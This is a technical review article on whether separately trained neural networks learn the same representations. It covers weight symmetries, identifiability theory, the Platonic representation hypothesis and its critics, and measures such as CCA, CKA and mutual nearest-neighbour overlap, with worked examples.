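# Universality and convergence of learned representations across neural networks

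## What it would mean for two models to learn the same thing

In neural network research, universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal features and circuits. Convergence is the claim that networks become more alike as they grow or improve. Either can be true without the other, since a group of models may be very alike but no longer becoming more so, or quite different but becoming more alike.

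Both questions arise because developers do not directly specify how a trained network works internally. They choose an architecture, a dataset and an objective, and gradient descent determines the rest by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights to reduce its error. Two networks that are equally good at recognising dogs, or at predicting the next word of a text, may work in the same way internally or in quite different ways, and comparing their scores will not show which.

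### The parts of a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then passes on the result, called its activation. The activations of one layer for one input form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a shared vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

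A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a text is about medicine. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) held that features correspond to directions in activation space (weighted combinations of neurons). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature must change the behaviour associated with it. They also treat straight directions as a useful approximation, because some features take other shapes.

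Neurons do not always correspond to single features. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated features.

A circuit is the set of connected model parts that carries out one computation. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

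To find features, researchers often use labelled examples to fit a probe, which is a direction or simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a small network that reconstructs activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training balances the accuracy of the reconstruction against the number of entries used. Each entry, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, for instance to make it more or less likely to refuse a request.

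### Why the weights cannot be compared directly

Many settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, so comparing two networks of the same architecture weight by weight can't reliably show whether they have learned the same thing.

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), the second computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is three times the first plus five times the second. For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are (4, 1) and the output is 3·4 + 5·1 = 17.

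Swapping the two neurons along with their connections changes the hidden activations to (1, 4) and the output weights to (5, 3), but the output is still 17. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights in the original network and halving its outgoing weight changes the activations to (8, 1) and the output weights to (1.5, 5), and the output is again 17. Neither change affects the output for any other input.

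Without the ReLU there is more freedom still. Replace the first neuron with the sum of the two and leave the second alone: the activations are now (5, 1), and output weights of 3 and 2 give 15 + 2 = 17. In general, any invertible matrix Q may act on a linear hidden layer, provided that the next layer undoes it:

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x.

ReLU blocks this kind of mixing because it acts on each neuron separately. Barez and colleagues say a layer with ReLU has a privileged basis, in which individual neurons are meaningful axes.

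Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue these symmetries by component. Neurons in a layer can be reordered if they share the same nonlinear function, ReLU neurons can be rescaled by positive factors, and linear layers allow any invertible map. Transformers combine several kinds of symmetry. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, computes its attention pattern from the product of two matrices, so a change to one can cancel an invertible change to the other. No nonlinear function singles out particular axes in the residual stream, so the whole space can rotate if the surrounding weights rotate with it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges such symmetries in a hierarchy from permutations through rotations to arbitrary invertible maps.

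Reordering channels alone produces an enormous number of equivalent networks. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski et al., 2015) compared image classifiers whose first layer had 96 channels, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁰ different orders. Nothing in training favours one order over another. The same seems to hold for rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied nine runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed in their seed, which determines random choices such as starting weights and data order. The best-fitting rotation between two runs' residual streams was statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation. McCann has not repeated the test on models with ten billion parameters or more.

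A fair comparison of two networks has to ignore differences that don't affect the function they compute. One approach is to match neurons by the inputs that activate them, whatever their position in the layer. Another is to compare how similar the hidden vectors for different inputs are within each network. If the hidden vectors for a set of inputs are the columns of a matrix H, then HᵀH holds the dot product of every pair. A rotation R leaves HᵀH unchanged, since (RH)ᵀ(RH) = HᵀH. A general invertible linear map Q turns it into HᵀQᵀQH, which is usually different. A researcher who compares these matrices is therefore choosing to count stretching as a difference but not rotation, even though a linear network can compensate for either.

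### Four levels of agreement

"The same" can also refer to different things about a network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, adapt the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain, and distinguish universality of function, of algorithm, of representation and of implementation (whether individual neurons or attention heads take on the same specialised job). A close variant, which divides representation into geometry and features, gives four levels:

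- **Behaviour.** The models give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- **Geometry.** The models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.
- **Features.** The models represent the same properties, such as a word's position in the text, whether or not the same neurons are involved.
- **Algorithm.** The models reach the output by the same steps. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of transformers trained to sort strings, which might or might not all learn the same sorting method.

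Two models can agree to different degrees at any of these levels, and any agreement is despite some particular difference between them. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) lists the differences of interest as training settings, model size, architecture, and language or modality (text versus images, for example). Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed, which is about the smallest difference possible, because they wanted a rough bound on the similarity to expect with larger differences.

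Two networks can agree at one level and disagree at another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, the kind in which Q can act freely. In its example, the network receives a random code for each of several items and must output the item's place in a family tree. The weights can be chosen so that the network solves the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. Another network with the same outputs has hidden vectors that mirror the tree. The two networks behave identically on the training data, but their hidden geometries have nothing in common. Networks can also have the same hidden vectors but compute different functions, because their output weights differ.

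The elephant example proves that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it. Braun and colleagues showed that among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data completely determine the similarities between items, leaving only rotations and reflections free. How much two real networks differ internally therefore depends on what constrains their solutions besides the task.

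Models can also match at one of the higher levels but not at another. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argued that the several circuits networks learn for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which had seemed unrelated, share an equivalent geometry.

### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

Networks that start from different random weights often reach nearly the same accuracy. In 2015, Li and colleagues put the question in its modern form by asking whether such networks "learn radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly" or largely the same ones. They called the second possibility convergent learning. Their four networks, which scored within 0.2 percentage points of one another, shared a core of features, but each also had some of its own.

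In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues extended the claim from features to circuits and called it universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the last of three claims they labelled speculative, and they described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might be wrong, and cited the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, two of them right and one badly wrong.

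In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks' internal representations are growing more alike even when their objectives, training data and modalities differ, and that all of them are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". Unlike universality, this is a claim about a trend. Its evidence is geometric, since the paper characterises a representation by the similarities it assigns to pairs of inputs. Earlier writers had considered an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world alike, and Huh and colleagues added that the common representation reflects the world that produced the data. In their measurements, agreement between language and vision models rose with the language models' ability but reached only 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1, which is why similarity and convergence need separate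 names.

### Three positions

Huh and colleagues hold that neural networks converge on one model of reality. They see an image and its caption as two projections of the same underlying events, and they think few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so larger and more general models have less room to differ. They exempt special-purpose systems, which may find their own shortcuts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between models cannot by itself establish that they have recovered the structure of the world, since models trained on large datasets might develop similar structures because those structures are useful.

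Other researchers think that models share much but not all of what they learn. Wang and colleagues, who compared a transformer with a Mamba model, expected the truth to lie "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum" between identical models and wholly distinct algorithms. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also rejects a common global organisation across modalities, but finds agreement in coarse structure instead. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to differing criteria for agreement, which range from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic hypothesis asserts agreement by the strongest criterion, while the evidence for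 it, overlap between neighbours, meets one of the weakest.

A third group holds that what a network learns depends on how its training went. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the output of every hidden neuron can be displayed as an image. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary gradient descent. Single components of the evolved network tend to control meaningful parts of the picture, while in the other network the same concept is split across disconnected components that interfere with unrelated concepts. The paper calls this a fractured entangled representation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, and doubt that scale alone will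 fix it.

Their demonstration does not refute Huh and colleagues, whose argument depends on many tasks and hardly applies to a network that draws one picture. But it does show that a perfect match in behaviour can guarantee little about how networks represent what they have learned. A smaller change than switching from evolution to gradient descent may also produce lasting differences. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), pretraining runs that differed only in their seed developed visibly different maps of their inputs early on, and the differences persisted. The maps are qualitative illustrations and cannot establish how deep the differences go, because rotation alone can make two identical geometries look different on the page.

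### What interpretability has at stake

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, usually analyze one model at a time because the work is slow. Whether their findings apply to networks in general or only to the model studied depends on universality. Olah and colleagues compared their programme to cell biology and asked whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had entirely different organelles. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that, in the second case, painstaking manual analysis of circuits would make less sense, and effort should go to automated methods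 that researchers can rerun on every model.

The level at which two models agree matters as much as how much they agree. Barez and colleagues call universality weak if only algorithms recur across models, and strong if representations also approach a common form. Detailed findings about one model, and the methods built on them, should carry over to others more readily if universality is strong, whereas even a complete understanding of one model might not generalise if it is weak.

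The terms "strong universality" and "weak universality" are also used in another sense. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) follows an earlier review by Bereska and Gavves, in which strong universality means that all models necessarily arrive at the same basic computational units, and weak universality means that models arrive at similar features when task, data and architecture are similar. The 2026 study relies on weak universality. The researchers wanted to examine Anthropic's claims about SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they had no access to that model's internals, so they ran their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. Llama was their proxy model, a smaller or open model that researchers study to learn about a larger or closed one. Their results are evidence about Claude only as far as the two models are alike in the relevant respect.

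## What theory says about when a representation is unique

Braun and colleagues' elephant example shows that networks with identical outputs can have different hidden geometries. Other theorists have looked for conditions that rule such cases out. They call a representation identifiable if the model's output distribution determines it up to a stated set of transformations, such as rotations. The larger that set, the more the representations of two models with the same output distribution can differ.

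### Identical predictions leave a linear map free

Most language models and image classifiers compute their final output in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), stores a vector g(y) for each possible output y (a token or a class label), and assigns the probabilities

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

The dot product f(x)·g(y) is called a logit. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f by Af and g by A⁻ᵀg (the inverse transpose of A times g) leaves every logit unchanged:

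(Af)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = fᵀg.

Suppose two inputs have the vectors f₁ = (2, 1) and f₂ = (1, 2), and one output has the vector g = (1, 3). The logits are the dot products of the input vectors with g, which are 5 and 7. Doubling the first coordinate of each input vector and halving the second gives (4, ½) and (2, 1). If g is scaled the opposite way, it becomes (½, 6), and the logits are still 5 and 7. But the cosine between the two input vectors has risen from 0.80 to 0.94. A model's predictions therefore do not determine the cosine similarity between its representations of two inputs.

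Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the converse: under one condition, a linear map is the only freedom left. Their proof compares the probabilities of two outputs, so that the normalising constant cancels:

log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₂|x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

If two models make the same predictions, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand side must be too. Suppose f(x) has M dimensions and there are M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model. Let those vectors be the columns of L in one model and L′ in the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input, so f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x). The single matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ therefore converts one representation into the other for every input.

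The diversity condition is that those M pairs exist, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 meets it easily, since it has about 50,000 tokens and only thousands of dimensions in its representation. A ten-class image classifier fails it if its last hidden layer has more than nine units. The two models may have different architectures, but they need the same set of outputs and the same M. The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, and identifiability is an open problem for earlier layers.

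Where the theorem applies, any linear probe that works on one model has an exact counterpart in the other, because w·Af′ = (Aᵀw)·f′. The theorem does not guarantee that angles and distances are the same in both models.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. They proved that the representations of two models with the same predictions still match up to a linear map, but only within the subspaces that affect the logits. Outside those subspaces, a representation can be distorted without limit. Some linear properties therefore hold either in every model with a given output distribution or in none. For example, suppose a question such as "Is the text written in English?" is appended to a passage. In some models, the part of the new representation that matters for the answer is a fixed linear function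 (plus a constant) of the passage's representation. If this holds in one model, and the directions involved all affect the logits, it holds in every model with the same output distribution.

Parallelism is less certain to hold across equivalent models. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model but not in another with the same output distribution. The two models are guaranteed to share this parallel only within the subspace that affects predictions. Yet researchers regularly find such parallels when they plot the main directions of the whole space. Marconato and colleagues conclude that something besides the output distribution, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, determines which of the equivalent models is learned, but their theorem doesn't identify it.

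### Nearly identical predictions can guarantee nothing

Two real models never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether the result still holds when their predictions differ slightly. Researchers usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which standard training reduces between the model and the data. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map brings their representations close together.

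The construction starts with a model whose inputs form clusters, each near the vector of its most likely label. A second model has the same clusters and label vectors in a different arrangement, so each cluster keeps its label but gets new neighbours. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models assign higher probability to the same labels. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001. This is because the representation, by the equation above, depends on the log-probabilities of all outputs, including very unlikely ones, whereas KL divergence gives unlikely outputs almost no weight.

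The same researchers saw something similar when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and restricted the final representation to two dimensions. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This pair illustrates the mechanism more than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 and two dimensions leave unusually little room for ten classes. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

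A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if two models' logits differ little on average, their representations are close to linearly related. KL divergence controls the logits only if no output's probability falls below some floor τ, and then only through the bound

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL.

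With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A student trained on KL divergence can copy the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that linear probes could detect in the teacher. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, students trained to match logits preserved those concepts better.

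### Contrastive learning and the statistics of the world

These results compare models that predict the same outputs, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns models that may share neither inputs nor outputs, such as one trained on photographs and one trained on text. Huh and colleagues argued for it using an idealised contrastive learner, which learns to tell whether two observations occurred near each other in time or were drawn independently.

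They assume that the world is a sequence of discrete events, and that each modality is a one-to-one, deterministic view of them: every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events share either. The learner's positive pairs are observations within a fixed time window, and its negative pairs are independent draws. It scores a pair by the dot product f(a)·f(b). With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the best score is the log odds that the pair is positive, which by Bayes' rule is

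f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

Here P(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and b as a positive pair. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If a and b each make up 10% of observations and the pair (a, b) makes up 4% of positive pairs, their PMI is log(0.04/0.01) ≈ 1.39.

A one-to-one view only relabels events, so these probabilities are the same for photographs as for sentences, and both learners arrive at the same table of dot products. Because each dot product applies the same f to both inputs, the two representations can differ only by rotations and reflections.

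The argument also assumes that some f can produce the PMI table, since not every table of numbers is a table of dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that such an f exists if the world is smooth enough. Their sufficient condition is demanding because it requires the PMI values of different events to lie in a band that generally narrows as the number of events grows. They call it "somewhat strict" and think it can be relaxed.

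The one-to-one assumption is harder to defend, because a caption omits most of what a photograph contains, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest, without proof, that in such cases the information the two modalities share limits how closely their representations can agree.

### Balestriero and LeCun's theorem

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) extended this kind of argument to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. In the version they analyse, an encoder learns to give both members of a positive pair similar embeddings, and a second loss term stops it from giving every input the same embedding.

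Their theorem assumes a finite set of world states, which each modality renders without losing information. It also assumes that the positive pairs in every modality link the same states with the same probabilities, that training reaches the optimum, and that the optimum is unique up to rotation. Under these assumptions, the encoder for each modality m maps state z to Qₘh(z), where h is an embedding of the world states shared by all modalities and Qₘ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This follows because rendering loses no information, so one can rewrite each encoder's training problem in terms of world states, and the rewritten problems are identical.

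The main difficulty is justifying the assumption that the representation is unique. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for a loss that minimises the squared distance between paired embeddings and forces the k coordinates to be uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance. The positive pairs define a graph in which states that are paired more often have stronger links. At the optimum, the encoder computes the k leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised matrix, excluding a constant one. These are unique up to rotation if there is a spectral gap, meaning that the kth eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. If the two eigenvalues are equal, separate encoders may learn different last dimensions, and no rotation will align them. When two modalities have different positive pairs, a further theorem bounds the disagreement between their representations by the difference between their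 graphs divided by the gap.

In practice, the choice of which inputs to pair matters. Two photographs or two captions of one scene are "good views" because they share only the scene. Two crops of one photograph, or two maskings of one caption, are "bad views" because they also share a viewpoint or a choice of words, which can't be recovered from the other modality. If cropping or masking preserves such details better than it preserves the kth most prominent direction of the world's structure, the encoder uses some of its dimensions to encode them.

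Next-token prediction resembles a JEPA with bad views, because the two views it pairs, the beginning of a document and its continuation, share an author and a style. Balestriero and LeCun prove the formal resemblance. They describe their argument that this leads to worse agreement with vision models as heuristic, so they tested it.

Their experiments used LeJEPA, a method that pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian instead of fixing only means, variances and correlations. They have not proved uniqueness for that objective, and a finite world cannot satisfy it exactly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA recovers a world's underlying variables up to a linear map, but the proof assumes that those variables change over time by stationary transitions with additive noise. The theorem for separate modalities therefore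 motivates the experiments but does not strictly cover them. Most of the image encoders also learned from crops, which are bad views by the definition in their paper.

The main experiments used text about web images. Each image had its original description and two captions written by a captioning model. The researchers trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on good views, on bad views or by next-token prediction. They then measured each encoder's agreement with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, as the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common.

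| Text model | Training samples | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good views, 109M parameters | 21.6 million | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction, 109M | 900 million | 0.111 |
| Bad views, 109M | 900 million | 0.088 |
| Good views, 109M | 900 million | 0.184 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15–18 trillion tokens | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15–18 trillion tokens | 0.154 |

The good-view model thus reached about the same agreement as next-token prediction with 42 times fewer samples. This ratio may be too high, because the next-token model might have reached that level earlier in training, and the researchers didn't score its earlier checkpoints. The ratio is 14 when measured in text tokens, since each good-view sample contains three texts. The score of 0.184 is an average over three seeds. A fourth run, with a different regularisation weight, scored 0.121, and the average of all four, 0.168, is still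 higher than the larger models' scores.

The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter models has a more serious weakness, because its captions contain visual information that ordinary text lacks. The captioning model processes images with CLIP, which was trained on matched images and text. In a smaller test, agreement fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when the researchers replaced the captions with paraphrases written from the web description alone.

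The comparison between objectives is sounder, because all three encoders read the same texts. Good views also add information about which texts describe the same image, but a control on human-written captions suggests that this information alone is not enough to explain the higher agreement with an image encoder. Training a next-token model on pairs of captions of the same image raised its agreement only from 0.042 to 0.043, while the good-view model reached 0.062. The proposed mechanism also appeared in this control, where the scene accounted for 80% of the good-view model's leading 32 directions, against 66% for bad views and 61% for next-token prediction.

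In a test on video clips, image and text encoders agreed most when both learned from good views. However, DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with an image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of a clip (0.132). This fits the theorem, which requires the models to share a pairing, whatever it is. Agreement between two models therefore shows that their training related inputs in similar ways, but it reflects the structure of the world only if the pairs are suitable. Even the best score in the table is far below the value of 1 that the theorem predicts under ideal conditions.

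### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Individual features are still hard to compare when a representation is unique only up to rotation, because a rotation can mix all of them. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. If every activation vector is a multiple of a single dictionary entry, the vectors lie on lines through the origin, one for each entry. Any other dictionary of the same size that also uses one entry per vector must have entries along the same lines, so it can differ only in their order and scale. If each vector combines two entries, the vectors lie on planes, and the entries lie along the lines where the planes meet.

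More generally, suppose each vector is an exact linear combination of at most k dictionary entries, and any 2k entries are linearly independent. Then no vector can be written as two different combinations of this kind, because their difference would be a combination of at most 2k entries that equals zero. The dictionary is also unique up to order and scale if its size is fixed and the data contain enough examples of enough different combinations. It may have more entries than the space has dimensions, as superposition requires.

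Under these conditions, two models can have identical features and sparse codes even if they place inputs at quite different distances from one another. If an invertible matrix A maps the first model's activations to the second's, it also maps the first model's dictionary to a valid dictionary for the second, with exactly the same codes. The matrix need not preserve distances between inputs.

Sparse autoencoders do not meet the conditions exactly. They reconstruct activations only approximately, and researchers choose the dictionary size. A larger dictionary can give a common combination of features its own entry, and one entry can replace two features that always occur together in the same proportion. Training may also stop at a suboptimal solution. The theorem is therefore compatible with sparse autoencoders learning different latents in different runs.

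### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents must share a concept, without assuming anything about vectors or training. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition they call mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value is known.

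Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ alone determines its value and so does X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called natural. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion carries no further information about a distant one.

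Redundancy is sufficient because any variable that accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, including Bob's latent, must determine any information that X₁ and X₂ each provide on their own. It is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other. If mediation and redundancy hold with only small errors, Bob's latent still leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

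The agents then share the same information, but not necessarily in the same format. One might record temperature on a linear scale and the other on a logarithmic one, so the theorem allows far more variation in geometry than linear identifiability does. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each of the two parts of the world determines with certainty and that accounts for all of the dependence between them. Most interesting cases are only approximate. To apply the theorem to neural networks, researchers would still have to show that a network's activations encode natural latents.

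## How the similarity of two representations is measured

In theory, some models' representations match only up to a rotation, and others' only up to an invertible linear map, so researchers who compare trained models must decide which differences to ignore. Each similarity measure builds in such a decision. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation leaves the score unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) argues that a measure should be invariant to exactly the transformations the researcher considers harmless. A measure misses real differences if it has too many invariances and reports spurious ones if it has too few.

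All the measures below start from two matrices of activations, recorded as two models process the same n inputs, or matched ones such as photographs and their captions. The matrix X has a row for each input and a column for each of the first model's d_x neurons, and Y has the same layout for the second model's d_y neurons. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean first, so that adding the same vector to every row of a matrix doesn't change the result.

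### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction w in the first space and a direction v in the second along which the inputs' positions correlate most strongly:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv).

It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller space has no directions left. The usual score is the mean correlation across the pairs.

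An invertible linear map does not change the CCA score, because every direction in the old space has an exact counterpart in the new one. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, consider this suitable for neural networks because the next layer usually applies a linear map anyway. However, CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so a direction with nearly all the variance counts as much as one that contains only noise. Roeder and colleagues warn that noise can produce spuriously high correlations.

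Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the noisiest directions before applying CCA. It keeps just enough of the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, to explain a fixed share of the total variance (often 99%). Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change the result, but other linear maps do unless they preserve the retained subspace. SVCCA misses anything a model represents in the discarded directions. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations.

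A more basic problem arises when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. The activation vectors for the n inputs are then usually linearly independent, so some linear map takes them to any other n independent vectors. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure invariant to all such maps must give every such layer the same score. They also doubted that a measure should ignore how much a representation is stretched in each direction, as CCA does. The scale of a direction is informative because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions and separately trained networks have similar leading principal components.

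### Comparing pairs of inputs

Another approach is to compare the relations between inputs in each representation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each model. The score is the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation. With rank correlation and Euclidean distance, the score depends only on the order of the distances, not their size, so rotating or uniformly scaling a representation does not change it.

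Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one model times their dot product in the other. CKA is thus the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products. It is close to RSA, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a result that the two coincide under certain conditions if RSA first corrects for correlations among the dissimilarities.

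Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction changes it. CKA's weakness is that it weights each direction by its variance in both models, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose each model has two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. If the high-variance directions match perfectly and the low-variance ones are unrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is only 0.5.

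The Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best rotation R, reflections allowed, has laid one representation over the other:

min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The best R is UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. If both representations are first scaled to length 1, the squared distance lies between 0 (identical up to rotation and scale) and 2. It is less dominated by large directions than CKA. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, losing the small direction costs about 1% of the possible overlap, compared with 0.01% for CKA.

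Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mutual kNN) uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of input i's neighbours in the two models, then

mutual kNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Any transformation that preserves each input's set of k nearest neighbors leaves the score unchanged, however much it changes the distances or rearranges distant groups of inputs. The choice of k also matters, because the same k covers shorter distances when there are more inputs.

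### A worked example

Suppose model A places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and model B places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. In both models, the first and second inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the third input is closest to the second, and the fourth is closest to the third, so the mutual kNN score with k = 1 is 1.

In one dimension, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. After centring, the positions are (−2.75, −1.75, 0.25, 4.25) in A and (−27.75, −26.75, −17.75, 72.25) in B. Their dot product is 425.75 and their squared lengths are 28.75 and 7,020.75, so

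CKA = 425.75² / (28.75 × 7,020.75) ≈ 0.90.

The scores differ because B stretches long distances far more than short ones without changing their order. The six distances between inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in A and, for the same pairs, 1, 9, 10, 90, 99 and 100 in B. Measures that depend only on the order of the distances are unaffected, whereas CKA also depends on their sizes. CKA stays fairly high here because the fourth input is far from the rest in both models, but Shi and colleagues show that with many inputs, a distortion that preserves the order of the distances can bring CKA close to zero.

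| Measure | Transformations that leave it unchanged | What it misses | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | How much activations vary along each direction | 0.95 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling, and linear maps that preserve the retained subspace | Low-variance directions, and relative variance among the rest | 0.95 |
| RSA (ranked Euclidean distances) | Rotation, uniform scaling, and distortions that keep all distances in order | The sizes of distances | 1 |
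| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | Most differences in low-variance directions | 0.90 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (scaled) | Rotation and uniform scaling | Only the choice of axes and overall scale | 0.10 (0 is identical) |
| Mutual kNN (k = 1) | Anything that preserves nearest neighbours | Distances, and the arrangement of everything else | 1 |

CKA can also be high when mutual kNN is low. Suppose model A places six inputs at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and model B places them at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101. Both models have the same two distant clusters, so CKA is 0.999. But every input has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, so mutual kNN with k = 1 is 0. In practice, neither measure is always stricter than the other, although two models with a CKA of exactly 1 must also have the same neighbours.

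### Why raw scores mislead

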